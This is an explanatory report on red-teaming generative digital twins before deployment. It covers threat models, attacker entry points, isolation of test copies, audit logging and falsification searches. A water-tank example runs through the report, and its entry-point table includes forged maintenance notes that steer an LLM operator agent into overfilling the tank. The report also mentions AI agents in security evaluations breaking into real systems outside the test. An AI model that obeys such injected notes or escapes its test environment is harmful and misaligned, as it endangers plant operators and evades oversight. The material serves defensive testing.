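# Red-teaming generative digital twins before deployment

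## What a generative digital twin is and what red-teaming it means

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system that uses data from the system to stay up to date with it. Engineers call the physical system "the plant", whether it is a factory, a reactor, a power grid or a communications network. They use twins to monitor equipment, predict wear and try out changes before making them. In a generative digital twin, learned models, which are fitted to data, write the simulation code, predict the plant's state, generate scenarios or make operating decisions. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as an adversary. Red-teaming a generative twin before real equipment depends on it means looking for the inputs, faults and messages that make it fail.

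The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) traces the term "digital twin" to planning work at NASA around 2010, and the underlying idea to Michael Grieves's earlier work on managing products over their life cycle. Aerospace engineers were the early users, and they mostly used it to track the condition of airframes and engines. The idea has since spread to power grids, cities, farms and hospital patients, and its meaning has become less precise.

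### Model, shadow and twin

A water tank is enough to show the differences. The tank is 3 metres tall with a floor of 2 square metres. A pump adds 10 litres of water a second and an open drain removes 6. A level sensor reports the height of the water to a controller, which switches the pump on when the reading falls to 1 metre and off when it reaches 2. The physics fits in one line:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{q_{in} - q_{out}}{A}$$

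Here h is the water level, q_in and q_out are the flows in and out, and A is the floor area. With the pump running and the drain open, the level rises 2 millimetres a second, so it takes 500 seconds to climb from 1 metre to 2. If the pump then failed to stop, the water would reach the rim 500 seconds later.

Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, sorted the manufacturing literature by how closely data tie the computer model to the physical object. A digital model has no automatic link in either direction. An engineer types in today's level and runs the equation, and if the level changes an hour later, the model doesn't update. In a digital shadow, the sensor automatically sends its readings to the computer, so the modelled level follows the real one, but nothing flows back by itself. A digital twin, in this strict sense, has automatic flow both ways.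 The computer might forecast heavy demand in the evening and raise the controller's switch-off level from 2 metres to 2.3 without human input. Kritzinger and colleagues found little literature on such twins and more on models and shadows.

The National Academies' definition also centres on two-way interaction, but the return path can run through a person, so a program that advises an operator to stop the pump can qualify. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, defines a digital twin more loosely as an electronic representation of a real-world entity, and doesn't mention a data link. Several experts told the National Academies' committee that the term has no agreed definition.

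For red-teaming, the data links between a system and its physical counterpart matter more than the system's label, because harm can pass through those links. An attacker can falsify a sensor reading sent to a shadow or a twin, but a digital model has only manually entered figures to tamper with. A bad forecast may control the pump directly, or it may affect the pump only if an operator acts on it. The National Academies' reading is more useful here because an operator who trusts an incorrect display can also cause a flood.

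### Where learned models enter

*Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) arranges the uses of AI along a twin's life cycle: modelling the physical system, mirroring it in a simulator, intervening in it through prediction and optimisation, and managing it autonomously. A red team needs a slightly different division, based on what the learned model outputs, because the output is what can be wrong. This gives four roles, which are producing code, predictions, scenarios and actions.

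A language model can write the simulation code from a description of the tank. Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this for factories in *Generative Digital Twins*, using a layout sketch and a text prompt. Strictly, the result is a digital model rather than a digital twin, because it has no sensor feed. Code generated this way can run without errors and still get the pump's flow rate wrong, for example by setting it to 10 litres a minute.

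Prediction is the role with the longest engineering tradition. The tank's equation can be solved almost instantly, but a detailed simulation of coolant flow in a reactor can take hours, which is too long for an operator who needs an answer immediately. Engineers therefore train a surrogate, a learned model that approximates the slow simulation in a fraction of the time. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, a 2026 survey, notes that the trained model can then be used in simulations more or less like any ordinary simulation model.

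Most surrogates return a single answer, but a generative surrogate returns a range of possible answers with their probabilities. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) writes this distribution as p(y | x), where y is the outcome and x is the information the twin has. Suppose the tank stands at 2 metres, the pump will not stop, and the data don't show whether the drain has jammed open or shut. If it is open, the level rises 2 millimetres a second and the tank overflows in 500 seconds. If it is shut, the level rises 5 millimetres a second and the tank overflows in 200. A surrogate that averages the two rates predicts an overflow in about 286 seconds, which is wrong in both cases and dangerously late if the drain is shut. A generative surrogate can return both overflow times, with a probability for each.

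A neural operator is a surrogate model that maps a whole input function, such as the heat along a cooling channel, to a whole output field, such as the coolant's speed at every point in the channel. ("Operator" here is the mathematical term for a mapping between functions, not a member of the control-room staff.) An ordinary neural operator is a predictor and is not generative in the strict sense, because it gives one output for each input and draws no samples. This report still covers neural operators because of their role in digital twins. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026), a study of reactor cooling, describes them as the emerging predictive core of twins for nuclear and energy systems.

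Learned models also generate scenarios. Serious faults are rare, so a plant's records contain few of them, and *Evolving Intelligent Complex Systems via Intellicise Networks* (2026) lists generating rare failure cases among the uses of generative AI in twins. *EdgeAgentX-DT* (2025), a design for military communications networks, uses a generator to produce timed sequences of events, such as the loss of a node at 50 seconds and jamming on a channel at 60. The twin simulates these events while software agents train against them, and domain rules exclude impossible ones. For the tank, a generator might combine a seized drain with a sensor that has begun to drift. The generator fails if it never produces a seized drain, or if it fills the tank faster than any pump could.

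Finally, an operator agent is a language model that reads plant data and proposes or takes operating actions. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, describes how this works. Software combines a task, the current state of the plant and a fixed set of instructions into one text. The language model responds with more text, which software converts into a command in a format that other components accept. The twin supplies the plant's state and the functions through which a command reaches the equipment. Given "level 2.0 m, pump on, drain open", an operator agent for the tank should return an order to stop the pump. Xia lists the continued need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions as one limit of the approach. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *NRT-Bench*, staff a simulated nuclear control room with five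 such agents.

One twin can contain all four kinds of model, in which case each model can pass its errors to the next. If the generated code leaves out the drain, a surrogate trained on that code learns to model a tank without a drain, and the operator agent treats the surrogate's forecasts as correct.

### Where red-teaming comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers and had independent teams play the attacker against classified systems. *AVISE* (2026) defines red-teaming in computer security as simulating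 attacks on a system to expose its weaknesses. AI developers later adopted the practice. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates the company's use of outside testers to its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. It also cites a 2023 US executive order that described red-teaming as an organised search for weaknesses in an AI system, often carried out with the system's developers.

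Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red-teaming has become too narrow, because testers probe the model and neglect the system around it. That habit would be hard to defend with a twin, because testers can't judge how much a 20-centimetre error in the tank's level matters without knowing what the controller will do with the pump.

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For the tank, suppose the attacker wants an overflow, knows the switching levels, and can shift the sensor reading by up to 20 centimetres but cannot touch the pump. The attack fails because the worst the attacker can do is make the sensor read low, so that the pump stops at a true level of 2.2 metres. An attacker who can freeze the reading can cause an overflow. A report that "the tank resisted attack" therefore can't be interpreted without the threat model.

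An oracle is the rule or reference used to decide whether a test run counts as a failure. Here it could be "the simulated level exceeds 3 metres", which a program can check without human judgement. Sometimes the twin itself is the oracle. *BALLAST* (2026), a defence for industrial networks, uses a twin to certify that an automated countermeasure is safe before it reaches the physical equipment, so a flaw in the twin can make the safety verdict wrong.

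### Attacking the twin and attacking through it

People use "red-teaming a digital twin" for two activities. In one, testers attack the twin itself to see whether an adversary can make it predict or advise wrongly. In the other, they use the twin as a test range for attacks on a controller, a network or an operator that would be too risky to attack in the real plant. *Security Attacks and Solutions for Digital Twins* (Suhail, Jurdak and Hussain, 2022) covers both the use of twins for security tests and the ways attackers can abuse them.

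Attacking the twin itself is subtler than feeding it false readings, because any model gives a wrong answer to a wrong reading. If the attacker adds 1 centimetre to the reported level, the tank's equation predicts a level 1 centimetre too high, which is not a defect of the equation. With a learned surrogate, there is no guarantee that the error stays this small. The surrogate may match the equation on every ordinary test and still, at some combination of readings, turn the extra centimetre into a forecast that is a metre out. The red team searches for that combination, using as its oracle the gap between the surrogate's forecast and the equation's for the same altered reading. If the forecast is too low, the twin advises the operator to keep pumping. An early example is *A White-Box Adversarial Attack Against a Digital Twin* (2022), which adds small perturbations to the inputs of a learned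 model of a vehicle's sensors. "White-box" means that the attacker can see inside the model.

The damage a corrupted twin can do depends on how it runs. Suhail and colleagues distinguish a replication mode, in which the twin stays synchronized with the plant, from a simulation mode, in which it runs in isolation on user-supplied settings. A corrupted twin can pass its errors to field devices in replication mode if the feedback is automatic, but not in simulation mode, which has no return path. However, an intruder can rerun an isolated twin as often as necessary to learn how the plant behaves, or change its parameters during a security test so that the test gives false assurance.

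Attacking *through* the twin lets security teams test a system without putting the real one at risk. A utility cannot switch off its grid for a penetration test, and *Advancing Security with Digital Twins* (2025) gives the risk to live systems as the reason for running attacks on a replica. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (2026) adds that security teams can repeat the tests as new threats appear. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (2026) describes an example similar to the tank, a twin of an industrial filling plant on which researchers inject commands, falsify measurements and flood the network with traffic.

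A digital twin can pair a real controller with a simulated plant. *Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) runs an unmodified controller program against a simulated power system and fuzzes both, feeding them many irregular inputs to see what breaks. Many twins treat the controller as a black box, so a flaw in its software stays hidden unless it affects the plant's signals.

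The frozen sensor is an attack of this type. With the reading stuck at 1.5 metres, the controller keeps the pump on because the reading never reaches 2 metres, and the simulated tank overflows 750 seconds later. The red team has learned that the controller relies on a single sensor and sets no time limit on the pump. But it tested the controller on a simulated tank, and the real tank may have a float switch, missing from the twin, that cuts the power at 2.5 metres. In that case the alarm is false. Missing a real fault is worse. If the simulated pump always stops at once on command but the real relay sometimes sticks, the exercise passes a controller that will one day flood the building. Both errors are failures of fidelity, which is how closely the twin's behaviour matches the plant's for a stated purpose.

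The distinction is slightly less clear for operator agents, because an agent may be both part of the generative twin and the target. An attacker might use a forged maintenance note to tell the agent that the sensor reads a metre too high and that it should pump until the display shows 3. If the agent complies, the simulated tank overflows. The attack targets the agent, but testers use the water level in the simulated plant to determine whether harm occurred.

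### How much evidence there is

Red-teaming generative digital twins is not an established discipline. In 2022, Suhail and colleagues knew of no earlier studies on the abuse of digital twins. Four years later, Roy and colleagues report no prior systematic study of how trained neural operators respond to hostile inputs, and Lee and colleagues believe theirs is the first benchmark to combine persistent, adaptive attacks with a team of language-model operators in a safety-critical physical setting. These claims come from different parts of the subject and support the same conclusion, though claims to be first deserve some suspicion.

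The evidence has to come from neighbouring fields. Research on learned physics models shows how small changes to inputs disrupt predictions, and tests of language-model operators show what hostile messages can make those operators do. Control engineers contribute falsification, an automated search for an input that makes a system violate a precisely stated requirement. It can be applied to systems with or without machine learning. Industrial security contributes experience with real attacks, including Stuxnet, malware that altered data travelling to and from the controllers of a uranium enrichment plant.

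These experiments cover only parts of a generative digital twin. The reactor-cooling models and the control room ran without a live connection to a working plant, and the factory generator takes in sketches and text, not sensor data. It is therefore an inference that a complete twin in service would fail in the same ways.

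## How an exercise is planned: targets, attackers, access and isolation

Red teams rarely attack a running plant, because an attack endangers live equipment and is hard to repeat. A successful attack on the real tank floods the floor, and someone has to clean it up before the team can try again. In a twin, the testers can reset the water to 1.5 metres, change one message and run the attack again. A computer solves the tank's equation far faster than water rises, so they can try thousands of variations in an afternoon. According to NIST, engineers can also sometimes fit measuring probes to a twin where they can't fit them to the physical object, though the probes may slow the twin and put it out of step with the plant.

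Live tests come last, if they are run at all. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets out an order for testing in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance written with the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of six other countries. The guidance, whose release the NSA (2025) announced on 3 December 2025, is for operators of critical infrastructure who are adding AI to operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. It covers AI in industrial control generally, not twins in particular. It advises operators to begin on systems built for testing, where a crude simulation allows fast repeats, then move to realistic non-production systems with real hardware, and only then to production. For the tank, this means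 testing with a wholly simulated tank, then with the real controller wired to a simulated tank, and only then with the real pump, with somebody standing at its power switch.

### From the harm back to the sensor

A plan starts by defining the harm in terms of what happens in the plant. For the tank, it could be "the true water level passes 3 metres". A 10 per cent error in the surrogate's forecast is not a suitable definition, because an error of that size might flood the building or change nothing. The definition uses the true level because an attacker who controls the sensor can make every reading look normal while the tank overflows. A plan often has to consider more than one harm. If the drain feeds a sprinkler system, an empty tank may be worse than a full one. With the pump off and the drain open, the level falls 3 millimetres a second, so the tank goes from 1 metre to empty in about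 five and a half minutes.

The team also has to decide where to get the tank's true level. A red team attacking the twin itself needs a reference that the attack can't affect, such as the tank's equation in a simulation. NIST, which finds the methods for testing twins unclear, mentions the option of declaring a twin untestable and treating it as the standard of truth, but that won't work here because the twin is the target.

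Next the team draws the path that data take from sensor to decision. Suppose the tank's twin contains a surrogate, which forecasts the level, and an operator agent, which can change the switch-off level. The sensor sends its reading to the controller and a copy to the twin. The surrogate uses the copy to make its forecast. The agent reads the forecast and the maintenance notes, then proposes a switch-off level, which goes either to a human operator for approval or straight to the controller. The drawing shows that the controller and the twin can hold different readings at the same moment, so an attacker could mislead the twin without changing the reading that the controller uses.

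### Where an attacker could get in

With the path drawn, the team can list the places where an attacker could interfere with it.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | A few minutes beside the tank, or control of the sensor's network | A reading frozen at 1.5 m keeps the pump on, and the tank overflows after 750 seconds |
| The twin's copy of the reading | Permission to write to the data feed | The twin forecasts from a false level and recommends a bad switch-off level |
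| The surrogate's training data | Access to the training files, perhaps at a supplier | Forecasts are too low only when the drain is shut, so ordinary tests miss the fault |
| Maintenance notes | A login that can file a note | The operator agent believes that the sensor reads high and asks for more water |
| Command link from twin to controller | An account that can change the switch-off level | With a switch-off level of 3.5 m, the pump never stops |
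| Operator's display | Control of the display software | The screen shows 1.8 m while the tank overflows |

The access an attack requires (middle column) deserves as much attention as its consequences (last column). An attack through the command link is the most direct, but it needs a privileged account, whereas a cleaner with a login might be able to file a maintenance note. The control-room benchmark by Lee and colleagues gives its attacker four channels of this kind. A team that ranks entry points by consequence alone will tend to neglect those that need little access.

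Safety devices belong on the list too. Suhail and colleagues cite Triton, malware that entered the networks of a Saudi petrochemical plant to reach its safety systems, which shut a process down when something goes wrong. If the real tank has a float switch that cuts the power, the team should ask who could disable it.

NIST describes five features of twins that create new security concerns, most of which appear in the table. Twins rely on large numbers of cheap networked sensors, which may send untrustworthy data or have too little computing power to run good protection. They also collect the measurements in one place, so an attacker who compromises the twin gets all the data at once instead of having to break into many scattered devices. Because operators see the plant through the twin, an attacker can falsify what it shows to trick them into damaging equipment or to hide changes from them.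 If the twin allows remote control, the attacker gains that too, possibly in a form that is easier to understand than the raw signals. Finally, common standards for describing twins would give wide access to them, and that access needs secure controls.

These concerns come from reasoning about the technology, not from tests or incidents, and NIST expects more to emerge. It also says that ordinary protections such as encryption, strong authentication and locked doors still apply. These matter to the plan because they determine how hard it is to get each kind of access.

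### What the attacker knows and can spend

A white-box attacker starts with the surrogate's internal settings and the controller's program, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Black-box tests are closer to what an outsider would face at first, but a twin that withstands them may still be vulnerable to someone who has stolen the files. Assuming the files will stay secret is risky. Suhail and colleagues observe that an attacker can learn more about the plant from a more accurate twin, and that carelessly archived or discarded twins are easy targets. A sensible plan therefore includes at least one attacker who already has a copy of the twin.

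The budget covers attempts, time and skill. An attacker with a stolen twin can rehearse thousands of times before attacking the plant once, so a test that allows only a handful of tries would underestimate the danger. Time matters just as much, because a one-hour test would miss a slow attack. Suhail and colleagues describe attackers who keep false values close to the real ones to avoid notice. If an attacker lowers the tank's reading by an extra millimetre every minute, an alarm that looks for sudden jumps won't go off. After about 17 hours the reading is a metre too low, and the pump keeps running until the water reaches the rim.

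Attackers may also be quick. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes one run in an isolated laboratory in which AI models went from breaching the network perimeter to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. However, the consultancy Booz Allen set the goals itself, and the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols. They also had to wait for human approval before anything physical happened.

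### Who has to be in the room

The process engineer knows how the water system behaves. For example, the drain can seize, and the pump takes a moment to run down after its power goes off. The pump can deliver at most 10 litres a second, so the tank cannot fill in one minute. Without this person, a team can spend days on physically impossible attacks.

A control engineer will ask what the controller does when the sensor's signal disappears. It might stop the pump, or it might hold the last reading. If it holds the reading, cutting the cable works as well as freezing the sensor and takes less skill. An engineer is unlikely to notice that every employee of the maintenance contractor shares one password, but a security tester looks for that sort of thing on arrival.

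The machine-learning engineer knows what is missing from the models' training records. If the records contain no shut drain, the surrogate's forecasts for one are guesses. The plan also needs repeated runs, because one safe answer from the operator agent proves little. CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different replies.

The operator knows how people work around the equipment, including details the twin is unlikely to contain. For example, the high-level alarm may sound every afternoon and staff may silence it without looking, or the manual shut-off valve may be three minutes' walk away. CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. It recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses, which for the tank could mean lifting the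 hatch to look inside.

One person can fill two of these roles in a small company, but the people who built the twin shouldn't be its only attackers. CISA's list of people who should govern AI in a plant also includes senior leaders and, where needed, the vendor. A manager with authority over the launch should at least be reachable, because the team may find a problem that should delay it.

### Isolation

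The team attacks a copy of the twin that runs on separate machines and receives recorded or simulated readings. The team removes the copy's command link, replaces real passwords with dummies and blocks internet access. It then tests the isolation, for example by sending a harmless, recognisable command from the copy and checking that it doesn't reach the plant's network. NIST notes that even the most secure networks have some connection to the outside, such as a USB stick that carries software updates, and advises designing every component to protect itself against all the others.

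In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents taking part in security evaluations had broken into real systems outside the test. If a twin has a live command link, an agent attacking it could reach the plant's pumps and valves. Telling the agent to leave the real tank alone is no substitute for cutting the link, because the agent may disregard the instruction or fail to recognise that an address belongs to the plant. Cutting the link is also necessary with an automated attacker that searches for scenarios, because it will try whatever its software can reach.

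When the team wants to test the link itself, it can connect the twin to a real controller with a lamp wired in place of the pump, so that no water moves. The lamp lights whenever the controller would have started the pump.

To isolate the finished system, CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no persistent access to the plant. A twin built this way can advise an operator but can't adjust the pump by itself, so it would not be a twin in Kritzinger and colleagues' strict sense. An owner who wants automatic control has to accept a larger attack surface. Where AI does act on equipment, CISA wants a human in the loop and a way to fall back on conventional automation or manual control. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. For the tank, the operator agent may therefore suggest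 a switch-off level but should have no influence over the float switch.

### When to stop

A simulated run can end when the level passes 3 metres, when a time limit expires or when the simulation produces a meaningless result, such as a negative level. The team should fix the number of runs beforehand, because otherwise it may stop when the results are convenient. The number also needs to be large enough, since ten runs without an overflow are much weaker evidence than ten thousand.

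Other events should halt the whole exercise, such as test traffic reaching the plant's network, a real password turning up in the copy, or the team finding a flaw that someone could exploit in the plant that same day. The operators need to hear about such a flaw before the next run. Anyone in the room should be able to call a halt without justifying it first.

Trials on real equipment need stricter limits, which the team can calculate. With the drain shut, the water in the tank rises 5 millimetres a second. If an operator needs three minutes to reach the manual valve, the water will rise 90 centimetres in that time, so the team would have to stop the trial at 2.1 metres, only 10 centimetres above the normal switch-off level. That is too little room for a useful test, so somebody should stand at the pump's power switch instead. CISA has a similar concern about AI that directly influences control,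 where problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### Records that another person can check

For each run, the log should record the starting level, the version of every model, the random seed (the number that fixes the simulation's chance events) and every message the attacker sent. It should also record the true level, the reported level, the forecast, the agent's proposal and the command that reached the controller, each as a separate entry. CISA asks operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to give the system an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. If the switch-off level jumps to 3.5 metres at two o'clock, the log should show whether the agent, the operator or the attacker sent the command.

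*SEAL-DT*, a framework published by Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues in October 2026, turns this kind of record into a full method. Each exercise begins with a "scenario contract", which states what the exercise covers, what it assumes and who owns each assumption, which actions it forbids and which services it may connect to. Every asset, such as a pump or a controller, gets a permanent identifier and labelled links to other assets, such as "observes" or "controls". These links form a map, and when a scenario runs, the software adds each message, alert, decision and piece of evidence to it. A reviewer can then trace a reported result back to the assumptions behind it, much as in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The method has ten stages and ends with a package in which every file has a digital fingerprint.

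The framework also controls what the twin may know. A simulator knows which messages are attacks, because it generated them, but the twin has to work from what its sensors and logs show. And an action that software requests is not yet an action that happens:

$$a^{app} = \Gamma\big(a^{req},\, cap,\, auth,\, safe(X)\big)$$

Here a^req is the requested action and a^app is the one that takes effect. Before an action takes effect, a guard, Γ, checks whether the system can perform it (cap), whether the requester has authority (auth) and whether it is safe given the information X available at the time. Suppose the tank's operator agent requests a switch-off level of 3.5 metres. The guard rejects the request as unsafe, so the applied action is "no change". The log records both actions, since the applied action alone would not show that the agent had requested a setting that would cause a flood.

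Messages that the twin does not observe also need an explanation. In the framework's traffic-signal case, a flood of 50 forged messages overflowed a queue and the twin observed only three of them, so detection fell to 6 per cent. A log of only the observed messages would have shown three attacks and no misses.

The industrial case closely resembles the tank. A controller regulates the level in one vessel using a level sensor, an inlet pump and an outlet valve. In the main run, Varlamis and colleagues sent six attack messages, all six raised alerts, and the level stayed at 5.0 metres. They also ran variations with an unauthorised command, a flood of requests, a faulty sensor, a skewed clock, an unsafe request to isolate equipment and a complete loss of observations. The flood of requests produced four alerts. The loss of observations correctly produced none, because the twin had no observations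 to check.

A level that never moves is weak evidence by itself, because it would also stay still in a model where attacks could do nothing. The tests in which the team deliberately broke its own rules are more informative. When the team let the twin read the simulator's hidden information, the twin raised six alerts without having observed anything. When the team treated every requested action as applied, the unsafe isolation went ahead and violated the safety limits. So separating requested actions from applied ones did prevent a failure, at least inside the model.

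The case is entirely synthetic. Its attack messages are labels, not real network traffic, its parameters are assumptions that nobody has calibrated against a plant, and its detector follows fixed weighted rules instead of a trained model. The case supports the record-keeping method, but it can't show how a generative twin would behave under attack. Varlamis and colleagues acknowledge its limited realism and list outside datasets, domain experts and red-team review among its remaining needs.

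Anyone who obtains a complete set of records also has instructions for attacking the plant. The team should therefore store the logs and the copied twin as carefully as the plant's passwords, and securely wipe the copy once nobody needs it for retests.

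## How adversarial scenarios are produced and scored

A definition of harm such as "the true water level rises above 3 metres" sorts test runs into passes and failures. But if a thousand runs all pass, a program searching for a failure cannot identify which came closest and are worth building on. Testers therefore give every run a score that drops as the run gets nearer to failing.

### Turning a requirement into a number

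Control engineers calculate the score with signal temporal logic, a formal notation for how measured quantities should behave over time. Suppose the tank's owner sets a stricter limit, that the level must stay below 2.0 metres for the next ten minutes, and lowers the pump's switch-off level to 1.7 metres to leave a margin. In the notation, the requirement is G[0,600](h < 2.0), where h is the level and G, for "globally", means at every moment from 0 to 600 seconds. A rule then turns the requirement into a robustness value, ρ, which is the margin by which a run meets it:

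$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 600} \big(2.0 - h(t)\big)$$

The minimum is the value at the worst moment of the run. In normal operation the level peaks at 1.7 metres, so ρ is +0.3. If an attacker makes the sensor read 40 centimetres low, the pump stops at a true level of 2.1 metres and ρ is -0.1, which is a failure. If the sensor reads 20 centimetres low, ρ is +0.1. That run passes, but the drop from +0.3 shows that lowering the reading helps the attacker.

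Other requirements have a deadline. The tank feeds a sprinkler system, so suppose the level must reach 1.5 metres within 300 seconds of the pump starting at 1 metre. The level has to get there only once, so the minimum becomes a maximum. The notation marks this with F, which means "eventually":

$$\rho = \max_{0 \le t \le 300} \big(h(t) - 1.5\big)$$

With the drain open, the level rises 2 millimetres a second and reaches 1.6 metres by the time limit, so ρ is +0.1. If a worn pump delivers 9 litres a second instead of 10, the level reaches only 1.45 metres and ρ is -0.05.

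To require both things at once, testers take the smaller of the two values. This works badly when the values are on different scales. With a limit on the pump's temperature added, a margin of 5 degrees counts as larger than a margin of 0.3 metres, so the search ignores the pump until it has nearly overheated. On/off signals also cause trouble. If the requirement is only that an alarm sounds, a run that missed the alarm threshold by a millimetre scores the same as one that missed it by a metre, so the scores can't guide the search. Sparse readings can also hide a failure. With the drain shut, the water rises 30 centimetres a minute, so one reading a minute may miss a short peak.

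### The search loop

Falsification, the automated search for a violated requirement, repeats the same cycle many times. For an attack on the tank's sensor, it goes like this:

1. Describe the attack with a few numbers. Here they are the errors added to the reading at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 minutes, each between -50 and +50 centimetres, with straight lines between them.
2. Choose values for the six numbers and run the twin for ten simulated minutes.
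3. Calculate the robustness value from the true level, not from the falsified reading.
4. If the value is negative, save the scenario as a failure and stop.
5. If not, add the scenario and its score to the record, and use the record to propose values that should score lower.
6. Run the twin again with the new values, until a run fails or the budget of simulations is gone.

Researchers often test such methods on a simulated car with an automatic transmission, and one requirement is that its speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes two runs in which seven numbers set the throttle at even intervals over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6, so ρ, the margin below the limit, is about +0.4. With full throttle throughout,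 it reaches 120.2, and ρ is about -0.2. The fourth point falls at 25 seconds, after the requirement has expired, but it still affects the speed reached by 20 seconds because the throttle starts to drop towards it at about 17 seconds in the first run.

### Choosing the next scenario

The methods differ mainly in how they propose the next scenario. Random sampling draws new values every time without using earlier results, so it can't get stuck near a bad early guess. It is the baseline for the other methods.

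Evolutionary search keeps a group of scenarios, drops those with the highest robustness values and makes new ones by altering or combining the rest. Attackers also use one variant, differential evolution, against neural operators. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results of earlier runs. The model estimates a score for each untried scenario and how uncertain that score is, and the next run tests a scenario that looks likely to cause a failure or whose score is very uncertain. The extra calculation is worthwhile when a simulation takes an hour.

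Reinforcement learning can train an adversary by rewarding it for moves that lead towards failure. The adversary can then choose each of the six sensor errors during the run, based on how the tank is filling, instead of fixing them all in advance.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest that compares these approaches on shared models. Each entrant gets ten attempts at every requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, and the submitted inputs are then replayed to check the failures. The table shows results for the speed requirement and for a requirement that the same car stay in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts and the mean number of simulations those attempts needed.

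| Method | Entrant | Speed stays under 120 | Fourth gear holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Baseline | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 47.9 |
| Simulated annealing with hand-written hints | ATheNA | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, 119.0 |
| Tree search with an evolutionary optimiser | ForeSee | 8 of 10, 472.6 | 10 of 10, 40.4 |
| Bayesian optimisation | Ψ-TaLiRo | 5 of 10, 1,131.7 | 10 of 10, 37.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | CRLFal | 10 of 10, 30.7 | 10 of 10, 23.3 |
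| Language model | GLLMPro | 10 of 10, 1 | 10 of 10, 161 |

The speed limit is hard to break by chance because the throttle has to stay near its maximum, with the brake off, for almost the whole 20 seconds. Random sampling never produced such a scenario. Simulated annealing, which makes small changes and sometimes accepts a worse scenario to avoid getting stuck, also failed, even though an engineer had set it to favour high throttle and low braking. In the gear test, random sampling did better than the language model.

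The figures favour some entrants over others. The means leave out failed attempts, so a mean of 1,131.7 makes a method that failed half the time look better than it was. Ψ-TaLiRo was limited to 1,500 simulations across all the requirements for the car, while its rivals could use up to that many on each. Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner. It is sensible for a red team to run random sampling first, since it takes very little effort, and then try a more sophisticated method on the requirements for which random sampling finds no violation.

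Some entrants reduce the number of slow runs by searching a fast approximation of the simulation. ARIsTEO, for example, fits a surrogate to a few runs of the original simulation, looks for failures in the surrogate and replays any it finds on the original. If a failure doesn't recur in the original, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the surrogate. A generative twin may already contain a surrogate, so a team could search that one the same way, provided it replays the failures on a simulation that the surrogate didn't produce.

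A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Part-X, another method in the contest, estimates what share of all possible inputs would cause a failure. In ten attempts on an aircraft's ground-collision system, it found no failures and reported an upper limit on that share that rounded to zero. But Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues made ten attempts on the same benchmark and found a failure in the first simulation every time. The starting conditions that cause failure may be too small a share of the possibilities to show up in the rounded estimate, but an attacker who can choose the starting conditions could still use them.

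### Language models as attackers

A language model can use the meaning of the labels, which ordinary optimisers ignore. In the loop built by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, the model receives the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten latest scenarios with their scores. It also receives a description of how the outputs changed in each scenario and the moment that determined the score. For the tank, the description might state that the level peaked at 1.9 metres after 450 seconds. The model then returns one new scenario, which the simulator runs.

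With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, this method matched or beat the 2025 contest's leading tool for each requirement in 14 of 21 cases. On six of them, it found a failure in the first simulation every time. It was limited to 100 simulations per attempt, while the other tools were allowed 1,500.

Most of the advantage seems to come from the labels. When the inputs had only numbers, a smaller model, gpt-5-nano, needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one of ten attempts. When the prompt named the throttle, brake and speed and stated the requirement, it succeeded every time and needed an average of 1.4. With those names, the answer can be guessed from everyday knowledge of driving. The models may also remember it, because the car benchmark has been public since 2015. Removing the names removes the cue for both reasoning and memory, so this comparison can't separate the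 two.

The method did poorly where the signal labels were uninformative or the score stayed flat. It never found a violation of two of the gear requirements, for which the score changes only when the gear does. On a neural network that positions a magnet, it succeeded once in ten attempts, after 97 simulations, while random sampling succeeded every time and needed about 39. Plants often label signals with codes such as "LT-4107", so a red team would have to supply plain descriptions to expect results like those for the car.

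Language models are also slow. The strongest one took 82 seconds per proposal on the car benchmark. If a simulation takes a hundredth of a second, random sampling could try about 8,000 scenarios in that time. Using a language model makes sense only when each simulation is slow.

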